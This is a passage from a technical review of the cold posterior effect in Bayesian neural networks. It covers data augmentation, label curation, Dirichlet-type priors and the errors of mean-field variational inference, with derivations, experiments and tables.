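Their simplest case is an unknown mean $\mu$. Each observation has variance $\sigma^2$ around $\mu$, and one makes $B$ copies of it by adding independent noise of variance $\sigma_\eta^2$. All the copies share the error of the original observation, so their covariance is $\sigma^2$. Taking this into account, the $B$ copies together contribute a precision of $B/(\sigma_\eta^2 + B\sigma^2)$ to the posterior for $\mu$. An analyst who treats them as independent would count $B/(\sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma^2)$. Tempering the likelihood divides its precision by $T$, so the mistaken posterior becomes exactly right at

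$$T = \frac{\sigma_\eta^2 + B\sigma^2}{\sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With four copies and both variances equal to 1, this gives T = 2.5. The four copies are worth 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones.

A temperature of 2.5 is warm, while the practical finding concerns cold posteriors, because the two count the data differently. The formula starts from a likelihood that counts all $Bn$ copies fully, so it has to reduce their weight. Standard samplers scale their gradient to $n$ images, which already divides each copy's weight by $B$. Relative to this scaled likelihood, the same posterior has a temperature of 2.5/4 = 0.625, which is cold. In general, the optimum lies between 1 and $B$ in the first convention and between $1/B$ and 1 in the second.

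The example shows how tempering can correct the count, but not why augmentation improves predictions. The four noisy copies contribute a total precision of 4/5 = 0.8, whereas the original observation alone would have contributed 1. Adding noise to a measurement cannot create information about $\mu$. In image classification, the extra information comes from the person who chose the augmentation, who knows that a mirrored cat is still a cat, an invariance that an untrained network lacks.

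*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) derives conditions under which augmentation strengthens the cold posterior effect. The main condition is that the augmented data provide more information about how the labels arise, so that the training loss follows the expected loss on new data more closely. Such data should get more weight than the sampler gives them at T = 1.

For regression with a general function $f$, Bachmann and colleagues find that the errors of two copies have the correlation

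$$\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\delta)},$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the label noise and $\delta$ is the change in $f$ when one augments the input. If augmentation never changes $f$, the correlation is 1, extra copies add nothing, and the best temperature in the usual convention is 1. At intermediate correlations, tempering reduces the error in the likelihood but cannot remove it completely.

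They tested the role of invariance with group convolutions, layers whose outputs change in a matching way when an image is flipped or rotated by a multiple of 90°. An ordinary ResNet-20 and one with group convolutions had similar best temperatures when trained with random crops and flips. Adding 90° rotations substantially lowered the best temperature of the ordinary network but barely changed that of the group-convolution network. They then removed a design feature that breaks the invariance and augmented only with flips and 90° rotations. In this setting, the Bayes temperature predicted almost as well as the best temperature. Adding a random rotation of 10°, to which the network was not invariant, made cooling useful again.

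These experiments are well aimed, since they change the network's response to one transformation and the optimum moves as predicted. But they match the intuition behind the formula better than the formula itself. They varied the invariance of the network being trained, whereas $f$ in the formula is the true function. Anyone who copies labels to flipped images already assumes that flips do not change the true function's output, so the formula, taken literally, predicts no cold posterior effect for any network.

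Bachmann and colleagues also found that the best temperature was the same whether they tempered the whole posterior or only the likelihood. This suggests that the benefit of cooling a classifier trained with augmented data comes from the likelihood, as the earlier comparison of prior scales in Wenzel and colleagues' ResNet also indicated.

### Valid likelihoods, and the effect remains

In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) argue that augmentation does not enlarge the dataset, because a human labelled only the original image and the labels of its copies are not independent. An image has infinitely many rotations, so if each were a new observation, the data would overwhelm any prior. Bachmann and colleagues respond that modelling the correlation between copies solves this problem, since even infinitely many correlated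 copies carry limited information.

Nabarro and colleagues object to the usual procedure for a different reason, which is that the averaged loss does not correspond to any distribution over labels. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one version of an image and 0.5 on another, with "dog" as the only alternative. Averaging the log probabilities is equivalent to taking geometric means of the probabilities, which are 0.67 for cat and 0.22 for dog. These sum to 0.89 instead of 1, and the shortfall depends on the weights, so it distorts the posterior.

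They built two likelihoods without this fault. One averages the network's probabilities over the versions, which gives 0.7 for cat in this example. The other averages the logits and then applies the softmax, which gives 0.75. Averaging logits is the same as rescaling the geometric means to sum to one, so the second likelihood differs from the averaged loss only in being normalised.

Averaging logits and averaging probabilities can give very different results when a network's predictions for two augmented versions of an image disagree. If the logits for the two classes are 10 and −10 on one version and −1 and 1 on the other, averaging the logits gives the first class a probability above 99.9%, whereas averaging the probabilities gives it 56%. Averaging probabilities therefore penalises a network whose predictions change between versions of a training image, which pushes it towards invariance.

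With random crops and flips, averaging over all versions of an image takes too much computation to do at every step. Nabarro and colleagues approximated the average with eight random versions per image, which gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood that tightens as the number of versions grows. With a single version, both likelihoods reduce to the usual averaged loss. They also ran a variant with eight fixed versions per image, for which the likelihood is exact.

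Nabarro and colleagues sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with the code of Fortuin and colleagues, keeping 300 networks per run. They found hardly any cold posterior effect without augmentation and a clear one with ordinary augmentation. The effect remained in three of the four runs with valid likelihoods. The best predictions came from averaging probabilities over randomly augmented versions of each image at T = 0.001. They conclude that one cannot dismiss the effect as a by-product of an invalid likelihood.

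The exception was the run that averaged logits over eight fixed versions, where T = 1 was best. Nabarro and colleagues set this run aside because its predictions were much worse than the others', which suggests that it is probably the wrong model. That is a fair reason to ignore it when choosing a classifier, but a weaker one when looking for the cause of the cold posterior effect. Only two of the four runs used an exact likelihood, and the effect appeared in just one of them.

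A valid likelihood also leaves the number of observations unchanged. When a network gives the same answer on every version of an image, both of the new likelihoods equal the ordinary likelihood of one labelled image. If augmented images should carry more weight than that, cooling will still help. Kapoor and colleagues similarly reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the labels badly, since annotators don't look at every possible crop before labelling an image. They derived another valid likelihood, with a term that rewards consistent predictions across versions, but found it hard to sample and no better in practice than simple tempering.

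### Which model should have its best temperature at 1?

Nabarro and colleagues reverse the HMC study's argument. The theorem in favour of T = 1 applies to the correct model, and they argue that augmentation improves image classifiers so much that a model with it must be closer to correct than one without it. On this view, the cold posterior effect in augmented models needs explaining, and its absence without augmentation is an artefact of a worse model. They suspect that curated labels or a bad prior cause the effect.

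Kapoor and colleagues call this reading "highly questionable", because a need for tempering is a sign of misspecification. But a model that needs no tempering is not necessarily good, since two errors can cancel at T = 1. The accuracies support Nabarro and colleagues on the practical question. In the rerun of the original code, the best unaugmented classifier at T = 1 was about four percentage points less accurate than the best augmented one at T = 0.1, so giving up augmentation to make T = 1 work well would not be worth the lost accuracy.

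Data augmentation is often enough to cause the cold posterior effect. In several independent experiments, adding random crops and flips produced a clear effect in a standard ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Augmentation is not always enough, however. With flips alone, the best temperature for the ResNet-18 of Kapoor and colleagues stayed near 1, and a nearly invariant network gained little from cooling.

The cold posterior effect can also appear when nobody augments the images. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* reproduces the effect with curated labels alone and with the prior alone. Fortuin and colleagues also found it in fully connected networks without augmentation, although Kapoor and colleagues put the accuracy gain in that setting at only about 0.25 percentage points on FashionMNIST. In the rerun, cooling the ResNet-20 with crops and flips raised accuracy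 by about four percentage points.

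## Label noise, curated datasets and the likelihood

Benchmark labels are unusually reliable, and several researchers argue that a Bayesian classifier at T = 1 treats them as much noisier than they are. If so, a temperature below 1 would partly correct the mistake.

### A classifier has no setting for label noise

In regression with Gaussian noise, the variance $\sigma^2$ determines how far observations typically lie from the true function. Kapoor and colleagues fitted the same Gaussian process to the same points with two values of $\sigma^2$. At $\sigma^2 = 1$ the curve missed many of the points, because the model treated the gaps as noise. At $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ it passed through nearly all of them.

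A softmax classifier has no separate parameter for label noise. Its likelihood for an image is the probability the network gives to the label, so the assumed noise depends on the weights. A network that gives "cat" 60% implies that four in ten labels for such an image would be something else, while one that gives 99.9% implies almost no noise. Someone who knows that the labels are clean can express this only through the prior, and most researchers use the same Gaussian prior whatever the quality of the labels. The standard model is therefore the same for clean and noisy labels, even though they can call for different class boundaries. When a few training points lie on the wrong side of a simple boundary, it is sensible to treat them as errors if the labels are noisy, but the boundary should bend around them if every label is right.

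Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single image and $C$ classes. Suppose that every combination of class probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_C$ is equally likely before anyone sees the label. This is a special case of the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$\prod_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c^{\,a_c - 1},$$

with every $a_c$ equal to 1. The mean of $\pi_c$ is $a_c$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. Observing the label $y$ multiplies the density by $\pi_y$, which raises $a_y$ from 1 to 2. The mean probability of the observed label is then $2/(C+1)$, or 67% with two classes, 18% with ten and 2% with a hundred. Tempering the likelihood adds $1/T$ to $a_y$ instead of 1, so with a hundred classes and T = 0.01 the mean rises to 101/200, or 50.5%.

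These figures overstate the problem for real networks, which use the same weights for every image. Training on thousands of images labelled "cat" raises the probability of "cat" for each of them, so a trained classifier gives that label a probability far above 2%.

Adlam and colleagues argue more broadly that common priors for Bayesian neural networks can greatly overestimate aleatoric uncertainty, especially on benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR. They ask how much one would learn by relabelling an image already in the training set. Relabelling a clear photograph of a cat would teach us almost nothing, yet under the uniform two-class prior above, one "cat" label still leaves a one-in-three chance that the next annotator will say "dog". They conclude that a colder posterior may better reflect our actual beliefs. They also found that overestimated noise can produce a cold posterior effect in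 Gaussian process regression, where inference is exact, so the effect does not require an inaccurate sampler.

### Images kept only when the labellers agree

Aitchison traces the clean labels to the way people build datasets. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly excluding one, and the dataset's creator, Alex Krizhevsky, then checked every label himself. ImageNet's creators accepted an image only after several online workers agreed.

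In Aitchison's simplified model, $S$ people independently label an image $x$, and each chooses class $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, w)$. The image enters the dataset only if all of them agree. Since the labellers are independent, the probability that they all choose $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x, w)^S,$$

and the probability that the image is discarded is

$$1 - \sum_{y} p(y \mid x, w)^S.$$

Multiplying the first expression over all retained images gives the ordinary likelihood raised to the power $S$, which corresponds to the likelihood-tempered posterior at $T = 1/S$.

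Suppose each labeller independently labels an ambiguous image "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3. Three labellers all say "cat" with probability 0.343 and all say "dog" with probability 0.027, so they agree with probability 0.37. When they agree, the label is "cat" with probability 0.343/0.37, or about 93%. The table compares this image with a clear one, for which each labeller's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

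| Labellers | Ambiguous image: chance of agreement | Ambiguous image: agreed labels that are "cat" | Clear image: chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 3 | 37% | 93% | 97% |
| 10 | 3% | 99.98% | 90% |

Curation removes most ambiguous images and makes the labels on the remaining ones more consistent. Agreement among labelers is evidence about the weights even when the label is unknown, because it suggests that the image is far from any boundary between classes.

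In Aitchison's curation model, the weights affect which images enter the dataset as well as their labels, so the likelihood is the joint probability of a retained image and its label, $p(x)\,p(y \mid x, w)^S$. Because $p(x)$ does not depend on the weights, the power of $S$ remains. The 93% is the probability of "cat" given that the labellers agreed, and Aitchison rejects it as the likelihood because it takes the image as given.

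But the discarded images belong in the likelihood too. Each contributes the average probability of disagreement over the whole pool of images,

$$\int p(x)\Big[1 - \sum_y p(y \mid x, w)^S\Big]dx,$$

which nobody can compute without knowing the pool. A cold posterior leaves this term out. The omission favours overconfidence, because the retained images reward confident networks and the missing term would reward networks that are unsure about some images.

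The predictions also differ. If the test images went through the same selection, the correct prediction for the ambiguous image is 93%, but a cold posterior still averages the probabilities for a single labeller, such as 70%. Aitchison therefore expects the best temperature to be only roughly $1/S$.

Simulations with a Gaussian process classifier support this. T = 1 was best without curation, and also with curation when the model used the full likelihood and was given the discarded inputs. Aitchison then trained on only the points where all labellers agreed, using the single-labeller likelihood. The best temperature was still around 1 when the test set included points on which labellers disagreed. When the test set excluded those points and single-labeller predictions were scored, the best temperature fell as $S$ grew, to roughly $1/S$. A small neural network tested on 500 simulated datasets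 showed the same fall, although with many labellers the curve was so flat that the optimum was hard to locate. In these simulations, cooling after curation therefore helped only when the test set also lacked ambiguous points, on which confident predictions would have scored badly.

### Galaxies, extra labels and wrong labels

Aitchison ran a test on real images from Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. One dataset had 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other had the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most, with the class proportions held fixed. Each dataset had 2,500 training and 10,000 test images. A ResNet-18 sampled with SG-MCMC classified the galaxies into nine types.

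Cooling helped much more on the curated galaxies, where the test error changed by a factor of about three as the temperature fell, than on the random ones, where it changed by about 20%. The remaining effect on the random galaxies must have another cause, and Aitchison suggests a wrong model or a biased sampler. Galaxies that people agree on are also easier to classify, so the two datasets differ in difficulty as well as in label reliability.

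The curation theory also predicts that cooling should be unnecessary when every labeller's answer is available. CIFAR-10H comes close to this, with about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Almost half of the images had unanimous labels, and more than three-quarters had at most two dissenting labels. Aitchison trained on these 10,000 images and tested on the 50,000 images normally used for training. Cooling greatly improved the predictions when training used the single original label for each image, but the benefit almost disappeared when it used all the CIFAR-10H labels.

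Aitchison acknowledges that this is unsurprising, since 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, much like setting T = 0.02. The defence is that Bayes' rule requires using all the data, including every label. Still, the result doesn't show whether the extra labels matter because of the information they contain or only because they strengthen the likelihood.

In the third experiment, Aitchison replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels with noisy ones. As the noise increased, the cold posterior effect faded and eventually reversed, so that temperatures close to 1 gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than colder ones. Aitchison argues that a bad weight prior cannot be the main cause of the effect, because if it were, label noise should make little difference.

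The reversal is strong evidence that the best temperature depends on label quality, but weaker evidence against the prior as the reason cooling helped. A very cold posterior fits nearly every training label, including the wrong ones, so noise makes cooling more harmful regardless of why it helped before. The experiment also doesn't isolate curation as the cause, since any classifier that assumed too much noise in clean labels should respond in much the same way.

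Aitchison's account also implies that tempering should help a single fitted network, because it places the error in the likelihood rather than in the averaging over networks. In a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, tempering the likelihood greatly improved the MAP estimate. For a MAP estimate, tempering amounts to using less weight decay, and Aitchison notes that practitioners commonly find that the best weight decay is smaller than a sensible Gaussian prior implies.

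### Clean labels without a cold posterior effect

Cooling stops helping on CIFAR-10 when models are trained without augmentation, even though the dataset is just as carefully curated. For this reason, Marek and colleagues cite the HMC runs of Izmailov and colleagues as evidence against the curation theory. The HMC runs on CIFAR-10 covered only T = 1, so the comparison of temperatures relies on the accompanying SG-MCMC runs.

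This objection rules out a large effect from curation alone at the strength found in CIFAR-10, but curation could still matter in combination with augmentation. Augmentation softens the likelihood, which does the most harm when the labels are clean enough to justify a sharp one. When labels are noisy, a softer likelihood protects the network from fitting the errors. Aitchison's galaxy and CIFAR-10H experiments both used augmented images, so this combination could explain why cooling helped with clean labels there but not in the HMC study. Nobody has tested this directly by varying label noise and augmentation in the same experiment with an accurate sampler.

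Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2020) describe the problem more generally in the subtitle of *Why Cold Posteriors?*, as the "suboptimal generalization of optimal Bayes estimates". Later researchers cite the paper in support of different explanations. Cheng and colleagues group it with explanations based on the likelihood, while Kapoor and colleagues cite it for both misspecified priors and augmentation. These readings are compatible because a Bayes estimate is optimal only under the assumed model, and each of these faults makes that model wrong.

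### A prior that favours confident predictions

If the trouble is that the model expects noisy labels, one can change that expectation without tempering. Kapoor and colleagues do so by replacing the uniform distribution over class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal a small number $\alpha$. They multiply the Gaussian weight prior by this density at each training image $x_i$:

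$$p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{c=1}^{C} p(c \mid x_i, w)^{\alpha - 1}.$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density is high where some class probabilities are close to zero. Like the confidence prior described earlier, it depends on the training images but not on their labels, so one can combine it with the ordinary likelihood.

In the single-image calculation, one label now gives the observed class a mean probability of $(\alpha+1)/(C\alpha+1)$. With a hundred classes and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is 50.5%, the same as tempering at T = 0.01. With two classes it is 99%, so a second annotator would almost certainly give the same label. Adlam and colleagues think we should expect this agreement.

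Kapoor and colleagues found this model numerically unstable and used a Gaussian approximation from earlier work on Gaussian processes. It gives each logit a normal distribution with variance and mean

$$s_c^2 = \log\left(\frac{1}{a_c} + 1\right), \qquad \mu_c = \log a_c - \frac{s_c^2}{2},$$

where $a_c$ is $\alpha + 1$ for the labelled class and $\alpha$ for the others. At $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the value in their main experiment, the labelled class has a target logit of about −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Every other class has a target of about −20.7 with a standard deviation of 3.7. Classification has become a regression problem in which the targets themselves demand near-certainty.

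With a ResNet-18 on augmented CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary softmax likelihood was most accurate at T = 0.001. The Gaussian model was about equally accurate at every temperature and close to the best result at T = 1, so it removed the cold posterior effect without removing augmentation.

Marek and colleagues later showed that the approximation changes the likelihood as well as the prior. It replaces the product of the Dirichlet prior and the likelihood, and they factored this replacement into a valid prior and a likelihood with a quadratic term. In a ResNet-20, neither part alone matched the test accuracy of a cold posterior. The success of the full model therefore does not show that a better prior with an ordinary likelihood is enough.

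### Why the plain Dirichlet prior fails

The Dirichlet density is infinite where a class probability is exactly zero. This is harmless for a distribution over probabilities, because the region near zero is so small that the density still integrates to one. But a network's weights are unbounded, so a logit can grow without limit as its probability approaches 1.

Marek and colleagues showed the problem by fixing every weight of a trained ResNet-20 except one bias in the output layer. As they moved this bias towards plus or minus infinity, both the prior and the posterior density grew without bound. With two classes and a large logit difference $z$, the smaller probability is about $e^{-z}$, so the Dirichlet factor for one image grows like $e^{(1-\alpha)z}$. Its integral over all $z$ is infinite.

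A Gaussian prior on that single bias would make the integral finite again, because $e^{-z^2/2s^2}$ shrinks faster than $e^{(1-\alpha)z}$ grows. In a deep network, a Gaussian prior on the weights does not always make the integral finite. If a ReLU network has three layers of weights and no biases, multiplying all the weights by $r$ multiplies the logits by $r^3$. If the network also classifies the training images correctly, then as $r$ increases its likelihood approaches 1 and the log of the Dirichlet factor grows like $r^3$, while the Gaussian penalty grows only like $r^2$. The posterior is then improper, and a sampler that follows the gradient drives the weights towards infinity.

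Converting a density over predictions into one over weights also requires a correction for how the network stretches volume, and neither team tried to compute it. So even a proper version of this prior does not give the network's predictions a Dirichlet distribution.

### Clipping the density

Marek and colleagues remove the infinity by putting a floor $v$ under each log probability:

$$\log p_{\text{clip}}(\hat{y}) = (\alpha - 1) \sum_{c=1}^{C} \max(\log \hat{y}_c, v) + \text{constant},$$

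where $\hat{y}_c$ is the network's probability for class $c$. They call the result DirClip. At $v = -10$, reducing a probability below about 0.000045 no longer raises the density. The density is now bounded, so its product with a Gaussian weight prior always has a finite integral.

The DirClip experiments used a ResNet-20 on augmented CIFAR-10 images, with eight independent samples for most posteriors. At $\alpha = 1$, where the extra prior has no effect, the network reached 88% training accuracy and 89% test accuracy. Lowering $\alpha$ raised training accuracy to 99% and test accuracy to almost 94%, nearly as high as with a cold posterior. The DirClip results all used T = 1 and the ordinary likelihood, so high accuracy does not require cooling, even with augmentation.

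From a random start, however, sampling worked only for $\alpha$ above 0.8. Below that, accuracy collapsed to 10%, the level of guessing. The likelihood pulls each prediction towards the correct class, but the prior pulls it towards whichever class is already most probable. Suppose a network gives nearly all its probability to a wrong class. A small gradient step on the logits then changes the log probability of the true class in proportion to

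$$2 - C(1-\alpha).$$

With ten classes this is 1 at $\alpha = 0.9$, so the network recovers from its mistake. At $\alpha = 0.7$ it is −1, and the mistake gets worse. The critical value of $\alpha$ is $(C-2)/C$, which is 0.8 for ten classes and 0.98 for a hundred, so the method becomes harder to use as the number of classes grows.

The gradient-based search causes this failure. In a three-class example, about 30% of random starting points led to a wrong class, although exact sampling would have put only about 1% of the draws in that half of the space. Starting from a network with 100% training accuracy avoided the collapse, but it required very small learning rates and at least 10,000 epochs per sample.

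DirClip's test likelihood was also poor. As $\alpha$ fell, accuracy rose but the likelihood got worse, whereas cooling improved both. Individual DirClip networks gave the true class a log probability below −10 on almost 10% of the test images, while the cold networks never did. An average over eight networks can still have this error if all eight make it. The DirClip average needed about 200 samples to match the likelihood that the cold posterior reached with about 20.

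This overconfidence arises because small probabilities raise the Dirichlet density whether or not one class stands out. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a prediction of 50%, 50% and almost exactly zero has several hundred times the density of one with 99%, 0.5% and 0.5%. In the trained networks, almost 90% of the log probabilities on training images had fallen below the floor.

### Testing curation, augmentation and the prior separately

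In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues tried to produce the cold posterior effect with one suspected cause at a time. They ran Wenzel and colleagues' sampler on a ResNet-20 with an $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior, at six temperatures from 0.001 to 1, with three random seeds. They measured the effect by dividing the test cross-entropy at the best temperature by the value at T = 1, so a ratio of 1 means cooling does not help.

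They first needed a setting without the cold posterior effect. Without data augmentation, T = 1 was close to optimal on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Both datasets are curated, which suggests that their usual level of curation is not enough on its own to cause the effect.

For a stronger version, they trained a classifier on part of the data and used copies of it as artificial labellers. Each copy drew a label at random from the classifier's predicted probabilities, and they kept an image only if all $S$ copies agreed. No cold posterior effect appeared for any number of labellers when they curated only the training set, but it did appear when they curated the test set in the same way. This agrees with Aitchison's simulations and suggests that cooling helps largely because the test set contains few ambiguous images.

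They also repeated the CIFAR-10H experiment with fewer labels per image. The effect was present with up to five labels but disappeared with ten, out of roughly 50 available. Slightly smoothing the original single labels and counting each one 50 times also removed it. The extra weight on the likelihood was therefore enough to remove the effect without new information from human labellers.

Turning on augmentation, with no artificial curation, produced a cold posterior effect on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

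To test the prior, Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of SVHN, ranging from 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation and with a constant number of gradient steps. They followed the reasoning behind Wenzel and colleagues' training-set-size test, that a bad prior should do more harm when there are fewer images. Curation theory instead predicts the same best temperature at every size, since random selection does not change the number of labellers. The cold posterior effect appeared as the subsets shrank and was strongest in the smallest, which Noci and colleagues call "a strong indication that the prior is at fault".

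The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A likelihood that gives labels too little weight also harms predictions more when labels are scarce, so a growing benefit from cooling does not by itself show that the prior is the cause. The effect also appeared in small subsets of MNIST and IMDB, but temperature hardly mattered on CIFAR-10, even in small subsets. Wenzel and colleagues had found a similar contrast between IMDB and CIFAR-10.

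A two-dimensional example illustrates what a bad prior might do. The researchers drew two classes of points from round Gaussian clusters, for which a straight line is the best possible boundary, and sampled a network with one hidden layer using all the data at every step. Cooling again helped more with fewer points. With 32 points, the average boundary was more complicated at T = 1 than at T = 0.01, and they suspect that standard Gaussian priors give too much weight to complicated functions. But they cooled the whole posterior, which both sharpens the likelihood and narrows the prior. Either change or both could explain the simpler boundary, and tempering the likelihood alone would have helped to separate their effects.

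## Errors introduced by approximate inference

A cold posterior can predict better than the Bayes posterior even if the prior and likelihood are correct. This happens when the inference algorithm returns a distribution that makes predictions too uncertain, because cooling removes some of the excess uncertainty. Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler for errors of this kind. Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) has a built-in error because it treats all weights as independent. Odgers and colleagues worked out how this error affects predictions in linear regression, where the exact posterior is available for comparison.

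In linear regression, mean-field variational inference (MFVI) underestimates uncertainty in the weights, as it is reputed to, but overestimates uncertainty in its predictions on inputs like the training data.

### Too narrow for the weights, too wide for the data

Take a model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with an $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior on each weight and noise variance 1. Suppose that all nine training inputs lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, at either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The data then carry information only about the sum of the weights. The precision matrix of the exact posterior is

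$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 9\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}10&9\\9&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The posterior variance is 1/19, or 0.053, in the direction where both weights rise together. It is 1, the same as under the prior, in the direction where one rises and the other falls. These variances are the eigenvalues of the posterior covariance. Each weight has a marginal variance of 0.526, and the correlation between the two weights is −0.9.

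MFVI gets the posterior mean right in this model. The variance it gives a weight is one over that weight's diagonal entry in the precision matrix, here 1/10. This is the variance the weight would have if we already knew the other one. In general, if $\delta_k$ are the eigenvalues of the exact covariance, the mean-field variance $d_j$ of weight $j$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{d_j} = \sum_k \frac{\omega_{jk}}{\delta_k},$$

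where $\omega_{jk}$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the axis of weight $j$ and the $k$-th eigenvector. These coefficients sum to one for each weight, so $d_j$ is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact eigenvalues. The exact variance of the weight is their arithmetic mean with the same coefficients. A harmonic mean never exceeds an arithmetic one, so MFVI never overestimates the variance of a single weight. In the example it gives 0.1 instead of 0.526.

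A prediction at (1, 1) depends on $w_1 + w_2$. Under the exact posterior, the errors in the two weights largely cancel, so the sum has a variance of only 0.105. MFVI treats the errors as independent and gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, nearly twice as much. At (1, −1), which is unlike any training input, the exact variance is 2, but MFVI still gives 0.2.

Odgers and colleagues prove that this holds for every linear regression with Gaussian noise and an isotropic Gaussian prior: averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one. The proof is short. Let $s^2$ be the prior variance, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $n$ the number of examples. For any weight covariance $A$, the average predictive variance over the training inputs is

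$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}A) - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(A)}{s^2}\right].$$

The first trace equals the number of weights for both the exact and the mean-field covariance. The second trace, which is subtracted, is the total variance of the weights. MFVI underestimates this variance and therefore subtracts too little, which makes the approximation too wide on the training data.

### More weights make the error worse

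Cooling the whole posterior multiplies the mean-field variances by $T$ and does not change the mean. At $T = 0.53$, the mean-field predictions in the example match the exact ones everywhere on the line $x_1 = x_2$. This is a cold posterior effect in a correct model, but a tiny one, since using $T = 1$ instead adds only about 0.002 to the expected log loss.

The error grows with the number of weights. With $P$ weights, suppose the nine training inputs lie along the line on which all $P$ coordinates are equal, each with a squared length of 2 as before. The exact posterior variance along this line is still 1/19, but each diagonal entry of the precision matrix is now $1 + 18/P$. With 1,024 weights this is 1.018, barely above the prior's 1, because the information about one direction is divided among all the axes.

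| Weights | Test input (squared length 2) | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | T that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Along the data | 0.105 | 0.200 | 0.53 |
| 2 | At right angles to the data | 2.000 | 0.200 | 10 |
| 1,024 | Along the data | 0.105 | 1.965 | 0.054 |
| 1,024 | At right angles to the data | 2.000 | 1.965 | 1.02 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field predictions are almost as uncertain as if the model had seen no data. On inputs along the data, using T = 1 adds 0.18 to the expected log loss, while the MAP estimate adds only 0.003. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated regressions with 2 and 1,024 weights, averaged over 10,000 repetitions. In the larger model, the best temperature was much lower and cooling helped far more. Setting the temperature too low also did much less harm than setting it too high.

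They state as a proposition that the mean-field predictive variance converges to the prior's as the number of weights goes to infinity. This requires the length of the input vectors to stay fixed as the dimension grows. If the size of each coordinate stays fixed instead, the mean-field variance in this example stays at a tenth of the prior's. The exact variance along the data falls much further, so MFVI still overestimates it by a growing factor.

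### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

No single temperature corrects all the predictions. In the two-weight model, the correct temperature is T = 0.53 for an input along the data and T = 10 for one at right angles to the data. The two errors are linked because the ratios of mean-field variance to exact variance along the posterior's eigenvectors always average exactly 1. In this model the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1. With 1,024 weights, one ratio is 18.7 and the other 1,023 are all 0.98, so T = 1 is almost right for unfamiliar inputs.

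Odgers and colleagues looked for this pattern in standard regression datasets. Their model, a weighted sum of 500 bell-shaped functions of the inputs, is still linear in the weights, and its posterior can be computed exactly. To get unfamiliar test inputs, they sorted each dataset by one feature and held out one end. They found the temperature at which the mean-field predictions came closest to the exact ones, using several measures of distance and 15 random splits. The best temperature was below 1 for training and ordinary test inputs. It was always higher for the unfamiliar inputs, and often above 1.

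These temperatures make MFVI imitate the exact posterior of the same model. They don't necessarily give the best predictions on real data, where the model itself may be wrong. But the experiment isolates the inference error, which studies that score only test predictions cannot do.

### From linear regression to neural networks

The theorem carries over to the linearised networks described earlier, at least for regression, because they are linear regressions whose inputs are the derivatives $J(x)$. In these networks the data also constrain a few directions tightly and many barely at all, which is the structure that makes the error large. There is little evidence for full nonlinear networks. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on one-dimensional sine-wave data, one with two hidden layers of 16 units and the other with two of 512. They used IVON, a mean-field optimiser that Shen, Daheim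 and colleagues introduced in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024). Both networks fitted the data reasonably well on average, but the wider one was much less certain where it had data. There was no exact posterior to compare with, so some of the extra uncertainty could be legitimate.

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues proved an earlier and stronger result about real networks in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022). For a fixed dataset, the predictions of the best possible mean-field approximation can converge to those of the prior as the network gets wider, whereas the exact posterior converges to a Gaussian process that fits the data. The proof assumes a fully connected network of any depth, Gaussian noise, standard normal priors with the usual scaling by width, and an odd activation function, meaning one with $\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$,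 such as tanh.

A linear network with one input and one hidden layer shows why. Its output at $x = 1$ is

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m b_m,$$

where $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the weights into and out of unit $m$. To predict a value $c$ on average, the exact posterior can correlate $a_m$ with $b_m$ very slightly in each of the $M$ units, as in the linear network of Kobialka and colleagues. A mean-field approximation has no correlations, so it has to move the means of the weights away from zero. Let these means be $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$. The average output is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_m \alpha_m\beta_m$, and the KL divergence from the prior is at least $\frac{1}{2}\sum_m(\alpha_m^2 + \beta_m^2)$. Since $\alpha\beta \le \frac{1}{2}(\alpha^2 + \beta^2)$, predicting $c$ costs a divergence of at least

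$$c\sqrt{M}.$$

For $c = 1$ this is 10 with 100 hidden units and 100 with 10,000 hidden units. The possible gain in likelihood does not grow with the width, so in a wide enough network the approximation does better by leaving the weights at the prior. The argument extends to tanh because a tanh unit whose incoming weights have mean zero also has an average output of zero.

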